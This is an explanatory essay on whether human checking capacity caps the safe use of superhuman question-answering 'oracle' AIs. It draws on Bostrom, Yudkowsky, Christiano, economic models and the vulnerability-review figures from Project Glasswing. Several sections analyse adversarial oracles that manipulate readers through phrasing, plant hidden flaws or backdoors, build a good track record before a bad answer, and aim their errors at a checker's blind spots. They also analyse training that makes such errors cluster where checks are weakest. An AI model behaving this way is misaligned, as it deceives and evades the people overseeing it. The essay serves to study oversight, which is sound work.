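# Does checking capacity limit how much a superhuman question-answering AI can safely be used?

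## What an oracle is, and what it means to check its answers

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to people's questions. It does not send emails, move money or run machinery. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, with first suggesting the name. Most of the literature is about systems that outperform every human expert, but the definition also covers simpler ones, such as a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic.

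Whoever runs an oracle has to decide which of its answers to act on, and it may give many more than anyone can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A day later, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

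### Why an oracle looked safer than an AI that acts

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worry that a superintelligent system could steer the future and that the motivations guiding it might be flawed. Getting those motivations right has proved harder than researchers expected. An oracle avoids part of the problem because it can act only through its answers. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

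Bostrom later compared the oracle with two other designs in his book *Superintelligence*, which Grace (2014) summarises for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" pursues long-range goals on its own. If asked for a bridge, a genie would build it, whereas an oracle would provide drawings that engineers could study, amend or throw away.

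So the extra safety depends on what a person does between receiving the oracle's answer and acting on it. If an organisation builds whatever the oracle designs, the oracle is in effect a genie whose plans people carry out. Human review also takes time. Grace notes that a daily check-in with a very productive AI would take little of it, but a requirement to understand every decision fully could make the whole arrangement very slow.

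An older objection is that "only answers questions" describes a system's output but little of what goes on inside it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argues that answering hard questions takes a powerful search, in which the system has to plan what to learn, choose ways of solving the problem and pick the few good answers out of an enormous number of bad ones. All of this is goal-directed work. One possible consequence, described on LessWrong, is that a system pursuing accuracy without limit would have a reason to turn all the matter around it into computers, because more computing power would make its answers more accurate.

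As Yudkowsky puts it, "human beings are not secure systems", and an oracle that can search for true answers can also search for answers that influence the reader. This is the part of the objection that matters to someone who receives the answers. Whether the oracle would stay inside its box is a question for the people who build it.

### How an answer can do harm

The most ordinary way for an oracle's answer to be wrong is honest error. Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers a month and gets 99% of them right, which would be better than most experts manage. An organisation that acts on every answer will then act on about 100 wrong ones a month, with nothing to distinguish them from the right ones.

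An oracle can manipulate people without stating anything false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle designed to give the answer most likely to come true. If it has a lot of freedom in how it phrases the answer, it may pick a phrasing that makes the answer come true. Suppose a regulator asks whether a certain bank will fail this month. Publishing a "yes" could start a run that makes the bank fail. Someone who checked the forecast by waiting for the outcome would then mark it correct.

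One proposed fix is the "counterfactual oracle". A subsystem occasionally withholds an answer from all users, and the designers use those occasions to make the oracle always compute the forecast that would be best if nobody read it. This removes the incentive to write self-fulfilling prophecies, but it doesn't help the regulator judge whether the forecast is good.

A design can also have a hidden flaw, so that it does what the user asked for but also something the user would have refused. For example, a program might run perfectly but contain a way in for an intruder. Some hidden flaws are omissions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to safely use an optimizer* objected that its threat model dealt with harmful things an oracle might put into an answer, when the things it might leave out are if anything more dangerous and can occur in answers that look safe. If the plans for a chemical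 plant were correct in every line but included no relief valve, a reader who verified them line by line would pass them.

(A correct answer can do harm too, if the person asking means harm. Bostrom lists misuse among the risks of oracles, and no amount of checking for correctness helps with it.)

### Which questions to ask

Before it checks any answers, an organisation can lower these risks by favouring specific questions whose answers people can check independently and whose solutions they can reverse. For example, a request for a better bulldozer is safer than a request for a redesigned world economy.

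The advice makes sense because it lowers the expected harm from acting on an answer. That expected harm is q × L, where q is the chance that the answer is still bad after checking and L is the harm if someone acts on a bad answer. Being able to check an answer lowers q, and so does asking a specific question, because the checker knows what would count as failure. Being able to undo the result lowers L.

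Engineers can check a bulldozer design by reading the drawings, building one machine and driving it around a field. Say this leaves a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fault, and a faulty prototype wastes $200,000. The expected harm is $2,000, which a manufacturer might accept. A plan for the world economy can't be tested on a spare copy, and its effects would take decades to appear, by which time the old economy would be gone. Checking therefore barely lowers q, the chance of a serious fault, and L, the loss from such a fault, is about as large as a loss can be.

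The advice has two limits. First, being able to reverse a solution helps only if somebody notices in time that it has gone wrong. If a fault shows up only after ten thousand bulldozers have left the factory, the solution is not reversible in any useful sense. Second, the questions people would most like to ask a superhuman oracle may well be more like questions about the economy than questions about the bulldozer.

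### What counts as a full check

In a full check, people or tools that do not rely on the oracle's word examine one answer thoroughly enough to act on the result. How thorough the check must be depends on the stakes. A glance is enough for a soup recipe, but a full check of a change to a hospital's dosing software might take a team several weeks.

A check is independent if it does not rely on the oracle's word. Asking the oracle whether it is sure fails this test, and so does running tests that the oracle chose if nobody considers what they leave out. Asking a second copy of the same system is not much better, because it will tend to make the same mistakes.

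The oracle can still help by explaining its answer, which may save the checker a great deal of time. The check remains independent as long as the checker confirms whatever the explanation asserts. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a check meets that standard. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one of the October papers so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, for the main technical claims, which it assembled from pieces scattered throughout the paper. Her check is still independent if she goes on to verify those claims and confirm that they are the ones the theorem needs. But if she accepts Astra's version as what the paper proves, her verdict depends partly on trusting a model closely related to the one she is checking.

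Checkers can also share a mistake without anyone deceiving them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. Euler assumed that such solids have no holes or internal cavities. For a solid shaped like a picture frame the result is 0, and for a cube with a cavity inside it is 4. Any colleague who made the same assumption would have approved his proof, and mathematicians needed about another century to settle the definition of these solids.

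The same thing happens with software. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. DeMillo and Lipton report that faults in Lean let through invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, a third-party checker, missed the errors too because the two programs shared blind spots.

This matters a lot when people combine checks. Suppose two checkers each miss 1 bad answer in 10. If their misses are independent, a bad answer gets past both 1 time in 100, but if they miss the same answers, the rate stays at 1 in 10 because the second checker catches nothing the first one missed.

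### A sudoku, a stranger's program and a diet

The work needed for a full check varies enormously from question to question. Three everyday examples from the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* cover the range.

Solving a sudoku takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, but checking a finished grid is trivial. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the grid matches the printed clues, since a valid grid with a changed clue solves a different puzzle. The check is the same regardless of who filled in the grid or why.

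A stranger's program can be about as hard to check as to write. Wei gives the example of a data-processing script, where understanding someone else's code and making sure it works takes as long as writing your own. By contrast, he says, a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. The layperson's check shows only that the pages load and the photos appear. Finding out whether the site also leaks users' messages requires going back to the code.

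The diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to propose, but Wei thinks it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population. Large numbers of people would have to follow it for long enough for slow harms to appear. Adding more checkers doesn't speed this up much, because most of the time is spent waiting.

People disagree about how often real questions resemble the sudoku. But an organisation that asks its oracle about diets will fully check very few answers, no matter how many people it hires.

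### Errors by accident and errors by choice

So far we have not distinguished wrong answers by their cause. The cause matters as much as the error itself, because a check that works very well on one oracle can be almost useless on another.

Some oracles err by accident, on questions that are hard or that their training covered poorly, regardless of who checks the answers. An adversarial oracle chooses its errors to get past the checker.

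Suppose that reviewers of computer code catch 99 in 100 ordinary slips but only 20 in 100 well-hidden security holes. (The numbers are invented.) If 95% of an oracle's accidental errors are slips and 5% are holes, the reviewers catch

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.95,

or about 95% of the errors. That sounds reassuring, and it is a true statement about this oracle. It is also an average over the errors that happen to turn up. An adversarial oracle makes no slips. It writes only the well-hidden holes, and against it the same reviewers, working just as carefully, catch 20%. In general, a check performs at its average against accidents and at its worst against an adversary that knows its weak spots.

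Even without anything like malice, an oracle can learn to give wrong answers that pass a check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI developers can train systems to do well at almost anything they can measure. If they measure whether an answer passes a certain check, training will favour every kind of answer that passes, including wrong answers that the check misses. The remaining errors will then cluster where the check is weakest, much as they would if the oracle had put them there deliberately. From the outside, it may be very hard to tell whether an oracle is malicious or was just trained this way.

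An oracle's track record is also weaker evidence if the oracle is adversarial. A year of good answers to similar questions is a reason to expect more of them when errors are accidental, but an adversarial oracle can answer well for that year and save a bad answer for an important question.

An adversarial oracle can't get a wrong sudoku solution past a careful checker, because the rows, columns, boxes and clues cover every way a grid can be wrong. But it could hide a flaw in a program. Suppose the program takes a 64-bit number as input, which allows about 18 billion billion possible values, and the checkers test a million of them picked at random. They will almost certainly catch an accidental bug that affects one input in a thousand. If an adversary has made the program fail on only a single value, the chance that the tests include that value is about 1 in 18 trillion, so the checkers would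 have to find the flaw by reading the code. To get a harmful diet past a trial, the oracle would only need to choose one whose harms begin after the trial ends.

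## The argument that safe use cannot outrun checking

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An unchecked answer from a system smarter than its users may be harmful.
2. Nothing but a full check makes the risk of acting on such an answer acceptable.
3. People can complete only a limited number of full checks a month.
4. So the number of answers they can safely use in a month is at most the number of full checks they can complete.

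Suppose an organisation's oracle gives 10,000 answers a month and its staff can fully check 200 of them. If the argument is right, the organisation can safely use at most 200 answers a month, or 2%. If an upgrade doubles the oracle's output to 20,000, the limit is still 200, which is now 1%. The real number will be somewhat lower, because staff throw away the answers that fail. If a quarter of them fail, 150 are left.

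The first premise is modest. Honest errors, manipulative phrasing and hidden flaws are all possible, and "may be harmful" requires no more than that.

The third premise is true of any organisation, and mathematics is a recent example. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), verification "has become the expensive step", because AI systems produce papers much faster than referees can check them. But the number of checks can change. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) breaks the work of checking a scientific paper into components. Some take only a skim, while others require working through the argument's internal logic. The author organises the argument once, but every later reader has to reconstruct it. Suppose the organisation's checkers have 1,000 hours a month and need five hours per answer, which gives the 200 checks.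 If better-organised answers cut that to four hours, they can make 250.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which rules out every reason for acting on an answer other than having checked it: that little can go wrong, that a quick test found nothing, that staff check a random sample, or that the oracle has a long history of being right. If any of these makes the risk acceptable for even some answers, the organisation can safely use more than 200 a month.

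### Answers used, value gained and checks made

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only about the number of answers. Most organisations care more about what the answers are worth. Getting 2% of the answers is different from getting 2% of the benefit, though the two are easy to confuse, and both are different from the number of checks.

Suppose the best 200 of the 10,000 answers carry half the total value. If staff can tell which answers those are and check them, they secure half the value by checking 2% of the answers. This ignores the few that fail the check. A limit on the number of answers staff can check therefore does not limit the value they secure in the same proportion.

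The value staff secure depends heavily on whether they can tell which answers are best. If they pick 200 answers at random, they secure only about 2% of the value. If they find half of the best answers and fill the remaining places with ordinary ones, they secure about 26%. If they find all of the best answers, they secure 50%, and more checking capacity then adds little. Another 200 checks would raise the total to about 51%, because only ordinary answers remain.

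Sometimes people can tell from the question how much an answer is worth. A hospital knows before reading the oracle's answers that the one about sepsis matters more than the one about parking. In other cases, the value depends on what the check is supposed to establish. For example, a proof of a famous conjecture is worth a great deal if it is correct and almost nothing if it isn't.

"An answer" is also an imprecise unit. Engineers who fully check one formula for the load on a steel beam can use it in a thousand buildings. A complete air traffic control system written by the oracle may count as one answer, but verifying it could take more than the 200 available checks.

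### What an unchecked answer is worth

The second premise can now face a direct test. The expected harm is still q × L, where q is now the chance that an unchecked answer is bad. If acting on the answer also brings an average benefit of v, using it unchecked is worth

v − qL

on average. This is positive whenever q is smaller than v/L.

Suppose the oracle suggests subject lines for a newsletter, with v = 1 and L = 10. A 1% chance of a bad line means an expected loss of 0.1, so using an unchecked line is worth 0.9 on average. If all 10,000 answers were like this, the 200 checked ones would be worth 200 units and the 9,800 unchecked ones would be worth 8,820. An organisation that refused to use unchecked answers would needlessly give up about 98% of the total value.

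Now suppose the answer is a change to a hospital's dosing software, with v still 1 but L = 1,000,000. At the same 1% risk, using it unchecked is worth 1 − 10,000, or −9,999. It would break even only if q were one in a million, and an organisation making 200 checks a month couldn't gather enough results of its own in a lifetime to establish a rate that low.

So the second premise, that only a check makes the risk acceptable, is false for the newsletter and close to true for the hospital. It is neither true nor false until the stakes are specified.

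The same sums help decide which answers to check. Without a check, the organisation chooses the better of using the answer, which is worth v − qL, and discarding it, which is worth nothing. With a perfect check it gets v, so the check is worth the smaller of v and qL. For the newsletter that is 0.1, so a check that costs more than a tenth of the answer's value isn't worthwhile. For the dosing software it is 1, not 10,000, because the organisation could avoid the loss by discarding the answer. Checks are therefore most useful for answers that are valuable but too risky to use unchecked. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes much the same rule for research, with human reviewers concentrating on claims that are uncertain, consequential and neglected.

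Checking also takes time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much of a job to hand to an AI and how carefully to check the result. If the check catches an error, the worker redoes the job by hand. Suppose the job takes ten hours by hand, and a two-hour check catches every error. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, delegating takes 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 hours on average. If the check takes six hours and the AI is wrong half the time, delegating takes 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 hours on average, which is longer than doing the job by hand. With a superhuman oracle, doing the job by hand is often impossible, so if the check finds an error, the organisation may have no usable answer.

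The calculation assumes that q is known and is the same for every answer, which may not hold if the oracle is adversarial. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers have L = 1,000,000 and the rest have L = 10, and the oracle gets 100 answers wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the errors are accidental, about one of them will fall among the 100 answers with high L. An adversarial oracle could put all of them there without changing the overall error rate. It could also spread an attack across several answers. Three changes to a program might each be harmless alone but together let an intruder in, so estimating L separately for each change would badly understate it. The calculation is therefore a good guide to ordinary mistakes in separate, low-stakes tasks, but a much weaker one if the oracle might be choosing its errors.

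### Answers too powerful to check

The most pessimistic version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Items 28 to 30 are about checking.

According to item 28, an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they would never think of, so they can't go through the possibilities themselves or see everything that would follow from what the AI proposes. Item 29 adds that an output has its effects through the real world, much of which nobody understands, so people can't tell by inspecting the output whether its consequences will be good.

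Item 30 applies this to what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI developers train their systems on. He offers this as a mild overestimate of how much power such an act would take, not as a recommendation. He argues that if people could already work out how to do it, they wouldn't need the AI. The plan must therefore depend on something the AI has figured out and they haven't, so they can't work out all of the plan's results. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

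Yudkowsky argues that limiting an AI to weaker answers that people can check is safe but not enough, because it wouldn't stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous AI a few months later.

For the organisation in the example, this would mean that its 200 checks work on ordinary answers but not on the answers that matter most. If the best 200 answers carry half the value but nobody can check them, the staff have to use their checks on the rest, and they secure about 1% of the value instead of half.

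However, the inference in item 30 from "people couldn't have found this plan" to "people can't check this plan" doesn't follow, because someone who couldn't solve a sudoku can still check the solution. The standard in item 30 is also very high, since it requires people to understand all the effects of an action before taking it. A full check only has to be good enough to act on, and people often act without that understanding.

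In item 36, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. He says they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. That seems right, but they could build one, run it in a shed for a summer and find out that it cools the shed and doesn't poison the livestock. They couldn't find out what the refrigerant does when it leaks. The engineers who introduced CFC refrigerants around 1930 didn't know either, and chemists worked out the danger to the ozone layer only in the 1970s.

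Testing can confirm that a plan does what its user wanted and still miss a harm that nobody thought to look for. This supports item 29 fairly strongly. It supports item 30 only if every answer powerful enough to matter also has large effects that nobody can foresee or test on a small scale.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that people couldn't verify such acts "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it fits poorly with practical experience in research and development, where verifying work is much easier than generating it in virtually every domain.

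He also rejects the idea that any one act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI might do, and by taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise have used to grow. If this is right, the valuable output could arrive in many modest pieces, and people could check each one. The limit on safe use would then depend on how many pieces they can check in a month, and would no longer be near zero.

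A weakness of Christiano's appeal to experience is that people in research and development mostly check the work of colleagues who are about as clever as they are and aren't trying to fool them. Yudkowsky anticipates this in item 30, pointing out that you couldn't guarantee that you had understood all the effects of a plan from a hostile human of your own intelligence, let alone from something smarter. Experience of checking honest mistakes is therefore rather poor evidence about an oracle that misleads people deliberately, though it is good evidence about one that errs by accident.

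Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also gave their views on the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Item 28 was among the items they agreed with most. On item 29, one member agreed strongly, and another mostly agreed but thought people might be able to evaluate the reasoning behind an output when they can't evaluate its consequences. Item 30 was among the most controversial. The two members whose comments on it appear both disagreed, one because they thought verification is easier than generation and the other because of the pivotal-act framing.

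Someone can consistently accept items 28 and 29 but reject item 30, because even if nobody will foresee everything a superhuman system might do, people may still be able to check some of its valuable answers. The team lists "How powerful does a system / plan need to be to save the world?" among the questions behind the disagreement, and this is probably the main one. Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to avoid if saving the world takes a single enormous plan, but it mostly doesn't hold if a few thousand smaller contributions would be enough.

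The other main disagreement is about how easy checking is. The best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post, is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, which is a stronger claim than that verifying them is easier than finding them. The difference matters when checking time is limited. If finding a drug takes 10,000 hours and checking that it is safe takes 1,000, checking is ten times easier than finding, but an organisation whose checkers have 1,000 hours a month can still approve only one drug a month.

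### A cap on the value of AI work

Economists have proposed a similar limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI will make work extremely cheap to produce, and that people's capacity to verify the work will then cap the value anyone gets from it. The paper is about AI agents that carry out tasks in the economy, but the reasoning applies equally well to an oracle's answers.

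Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating it is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. It falls quickly, because doubling the computing power halves it. The cost of verifying the result is

wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

The wage is what an expert checker earns, and experience is the checker's accumulated skill. Feedback time is how long the outcome takes to become known. It is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for an investment in a start-up. The full feedback time counts even if the expert reads for only an hour, because the expert is accountable for the outcome until it is known.

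Suppose the wage is 100, experience is 10 and a firm will pay up to 50 for a check. It can then afford to check tasks with a feedback time of up to 5, since 100 × 5 ÷ 10 = 50. More computing power does not change this. The firm could check more tasks if it had checkers with more experience at the same wage, quicker feedback or a bigger budget.

Work falls into four zones, depending on whether automation costs less than the human wage and whether the cost of verification fits within the firm's budget for checking. The names in the table are from Catalini and colleagues, while the examples are simple illustrations.

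| | Checking is affordable | Checking is not affordable |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone (solving a sudoku) | Runaway risk zone (designing a diet for life) |
| **A person is cheaper than a machine** | Human artisan zone (cutting hair) | Pure tacit zone (settling a family feud) |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If the cost of checking stays the same, the tasks on the right move into the runaway risk zone.

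The cost of checking may even rise. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work and lose it without practice. If AI does half of that work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", and cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. They suggest simulated practice as a replacement. In the example, the people who make the organisation's 200 checks might retire and leave successors who have never done the work themselves and can manage only 100.

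How well does the model support the claim that verification caps value? There are two problems.

First, the model comes close to assuming the conclusion. Productive work in the model is human work plus the verifiable share of AI work, so AI work outside that share adds nothing to production, even if all of it is correct. This restates the second premise as an equation. In the newsletter example, the unchecked answers were worth 8,820 units, but in this model they would be worth zero. Catalini and colleagues give reasons to distrust unverified work, mainly that AI systems will increasingly pursue whatever their owners measure at the expense of what those owners want. These are reasons to use a larger q for unchecked answers, but they don't justify setting the value of all such answers to zero.

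Second, the core equations limit the share of AI work that counts, but not the amount. If 30% of the work is verifiable and the total doubles, the verified work doubles too. That would be fine if one check were enough for a whole type of task. But if every answer needs its own check, twice as much verified work takes twice as many checks, and the organisation doesn't have the capacity for them. The paper recognises this elsewhere, stating that verification can't keep up with deployment and that firms will have to resort to triage and sampling. The cap that people quote from the paper therefore depends more on that discussion than on the equations.

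Commentators have mostly taken up the idea without disputing it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter about AI research, called it "a fun paper" that takes seriously what happens when machines can do most of the economy's tasks. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* uses it to support a narrower claim. It argues that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, but that certifying the work becomes the bottleneck where mistakes are serious and hard to see. This claim is easier to defend and close to what v − qL implies.

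*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a rival account of what limits people who work with AI. It divides human effort into specifying what is wanted and checking what comes back. For new and hard-to-check work, the total is roughly (n + c) × E, where E is the size of the task, n is the share of it that is novel and c is the effort needed to check each unit. With E = 100 hours, n = 0.2 and c = 0.3, people put in 50 hours. If checking took no effort, they would still put in 20, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell them what to ask for. An organisation that wants 10,000 useful answers a month has to come up with 10,000 questions worth asking. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time staff. Some organisations may reach this limit before they reach the limit on checking.

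### Why firms would skip the check

The limit applies only to safe use. The organisation in the example can still act on all 10,000 answers next month, including those it has not checked. Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will act on unchecked answers because it is profitable.

In the model, a firm sets its checking budget by weighing the cost of checks against the share of the harm it will have to pay for. If courts, insurers and customers make it pay for very little, it will spend very little on checking. Suppose an answer has v = 1, q = 1% and L = 1,000. Acting on it unchecked is worth an average of 1 − 10 = −9 to society as a whole. But if the firm bears only 5% of any loss, its own average gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it goes ahead, at an average loss of 9.5 to everyone else.

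Competition can make this worse. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes a market in which AI-generated attestations make fraudulent goods look the same as authentic ones, so both sell at the same price. A seller who pays for careful checks in such a market earns nothing extra and may lose business to one who skips them.

Something like this already happens with software. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, the journalist Murray reports that people try to review AI-written code line by line, but the systems produce more than anyone can realistically audit, and the code often ships anyway. Catalini told Murray that without investment in verification "we're accumulating hidden risk". The paper's historical examples include thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and the complex mortgage securities that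 banks sold before the 2008 crash. In both cases, people used the product widely for years before the damage revealed the missing checks.

Catalini doubts that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers will survive competitive pressure, and would rather change the incentives. The paper recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example above, the expected loss is 10 and the firm's benefit is 1, so the firm would stop using the answer unchecked once it had to bear more than a tenth of the loss.

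## Measuring checking capacity and finding out whether it is the bottleneck

An organisation can estimate its own limit in a month or two by measuring how many answers arrive, how long a full check takes, how many qualified checkers it has, what share of errors they catch, and whether the backlog is growing.

### Taking the measurements

Arrivals are easy to count, but the time a full check takes is harder to measure because it varies so much. Staff should log the hours they spend on every check, including those that end in rejection, and take the mean. If nine checks take two hours each and the tenth takes 32, a typical check takes two hours but the mean is five. The organisation's 1,000 hours a month are then enough for 200 checks, not the 500 it would expect if it planned around the typical check.

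The log should record hours of work separately from time spent waiting, for example for laboratory results, because waiting uses none of the 1,000 hours.

The 1,000 hours might come from ten checkers with 100 hours each, but checkers aren't interchangeable. If only one of the ten understands cryptography, the organisation can do 20 cryptography checks a month, even if the other nine have nothing to do.

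To measure how many errors the checkers catch, someone plants known errors in some of the answers without telling the checkers which. That person keeps a list so that nobody acts on a planted error the checkers miss. Suppose the checkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their false-accept rate is then about 20%, although with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If 20 of the month's 200 answers are bad, the checkers approve about 4 of them along with the 180 good ones. About 2.2% of the approved answers are then bad, and this is the q to use in working out the expected harm of acting on one.

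A test with planted errors only measures how well checkers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An oracle that made errors deliberately would choose other kinds, so a few of the planted errors should be the best-hidden ones a hostile expert can devise.

The backlog grows each month by the number of new answers minus the number checked. In the running example that is 10,000 − 200 = 9,800 answers a month, or 117,600 after a year. If the oracle then stopped answering, the staff would need 588 months, or 49 years, to clear the backlog.

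Most organisations will start with arrivals much closer to capacity, where rising waiting times give an early warning. In the simplest queueing model, answers arrive at random and the team works like one fast checker. The average time from arrival to verdict is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). With a capacity of 200 answers a month, the average is less than a day at 150 arrivals, three days at 190 and half a month at 198. So an organisation whose waiting times are climbing is probably near its limit, even if the staff still finish everything.

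### When a backlog doesn't matter

A growing backlog shows that checking is the bottleneck only if the waiting answers are valuable and too risky to use unchecked. If 9,850 of the monthly answers are newsletter subject lines, which are worth using unchecked, only 150 need a check and the staff have time to spare.

Even then, something else may be holding up the work. The direct test is to add checking time. If 10% more hours lead to about 10% more answers in safe use, checking is the bottleneck. If the extra approved answers just wait for the people who have to act on them, the bottleneck is at that later step, and the organisation should spend its money there.

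### The share of answers that gets checked

Programs can do some of the checking, which changes the arithmetic. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of output that gets checked:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × (capacity ÷ human load),

up to a maximum of 1. Here m is the share of checking that programs can do at any volume, capacity is the hours that checkers have, and human load is the hours they would need to check everything left to them. If m = 0.2 and checkers have half the hours they need, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the volume doubles, they have only a quarter of the hours they need and the share falls to 0.4.

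The meaning of the 0.6 depends on how programs and people divide the work. If programs fully check one answer in five on their own and people check half of the rest, 60% of answers get a full check. But if every answer needs both a program's check and a person's, only half of the answers get a full check, and 0.6 is the share of the checking work that gets done.

The running example has no mechanised checking so far. Checking all 10,000 answers at 5 hours each is a human load of 50,000 hours, and people have 1,000 hours available, so they can check 2% of the answers. If programs could settle 2,000 of the answers, the human load would fall to 40,000 hours and people could check 2.5% of the rest. The total checked share would rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.22, or 22%, but people would still have checked only 200 of the 2,200 checked answers.

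As the volume grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the checked share approaches m. An organisation whose oracle keeps getting faster will therefore eventually depend almost entirely on how much checking it can mechanise. However, the formula treats all answers alike, and Gan notes that it leaves out the error rate of unchecked output and how checkers divide their attention.

### Amdahl's law

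Amdahl's law gives the most that a faster oracle can do for a job that also needs checking. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. If checking took a share c of the original time and generation becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (c + (1 − c) ÷ s)

times faster.

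Suppose a design used to take 20 hours, 15 to produce and 5 to check, so c is a quarter. If an oracle makes production ten times faster, the job takes 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 hours, a speed-up of about 3.1. If production becomes instantaneous, the job still takes 5 hours, a speed-up of 4. Improving the oracle further can't raise that limit, but halving the checking time would raise it to 8.

The fourfold figure assumes that checking the oracle's design takes as long as checking a colleague's. If checking the oracle's design takes ten hours because it is unfamiliar, the maximum speed-up is twofold.

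It is also a figure for one job, and a whole department may gain less. Suppose a department has 15 designers and 5 checkers, all fully occupied, and an oracle takes over the design work. If the designers can retrain as checkers, the department will have 20 checkers and can finish four times as many designs. Otherwise, the five checkers can check no more designs than before, so the department's output doesn't rise.

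### Security flaws

The best public figures on checking at scale come from computer security. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its Claude models to look for flaws in widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Each candidate flaw is in effect an answer to the question "Where is this program vulnerable?" People review some of the candidates, and Anthropic reports flaws to the programs' maintainers, who are often volunteers and who decide what to fix.

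EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) give the counts from Anthropic's public dashboard. VulnCheck, a security company, is openly critical of the project.

| | Late August 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
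| Externally reviewed | 5,008 | 6,376 | +1,368 |
| Confirmed valid | 4,576 | 6,009 | +1,433 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

Candidates arrived more than eight times as fast as reviewers dealt with them. By November about 31,600 were waiting, which would take more than four years to review at the autumn's pace, even if Claude found nothing new. (The confirmed total rose by more than the reviewed total, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed how it counts.)

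Anthropic likewise says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

Review may still be worth doing, even though about 94% of the reviewed candidates were valid. Anthropic now lets maintainers skip it by enrolling their projects in *OSS Scanner*, which sends them the model's reports unreviewed. The early results at curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, were much worse than 94%. VulnCheck found that curl's developers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine.

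The curl figure and the 94% measure different things, although VulnCheck takes the curl figure as a reason to doubt the 94%. The 94% covers candidates that had been through review, includes duplicates, and counts a finding as valid even if the maintainers may choose not to fix it. curl is also one of the most thoroughly audited programs in the world, so flaws that are easy to find are rare there. The curl result does show that skipping the first review moves that work to the maintainers.

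In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. He adds that better reports take longer to assess. A report about a function that doesn't exist is easy to dismiss, but when a report correctly describes a bug, someone still has to work out whether an attacker could use it. An oracle that makes fewer silly mistakes may therefore increase the time per check.

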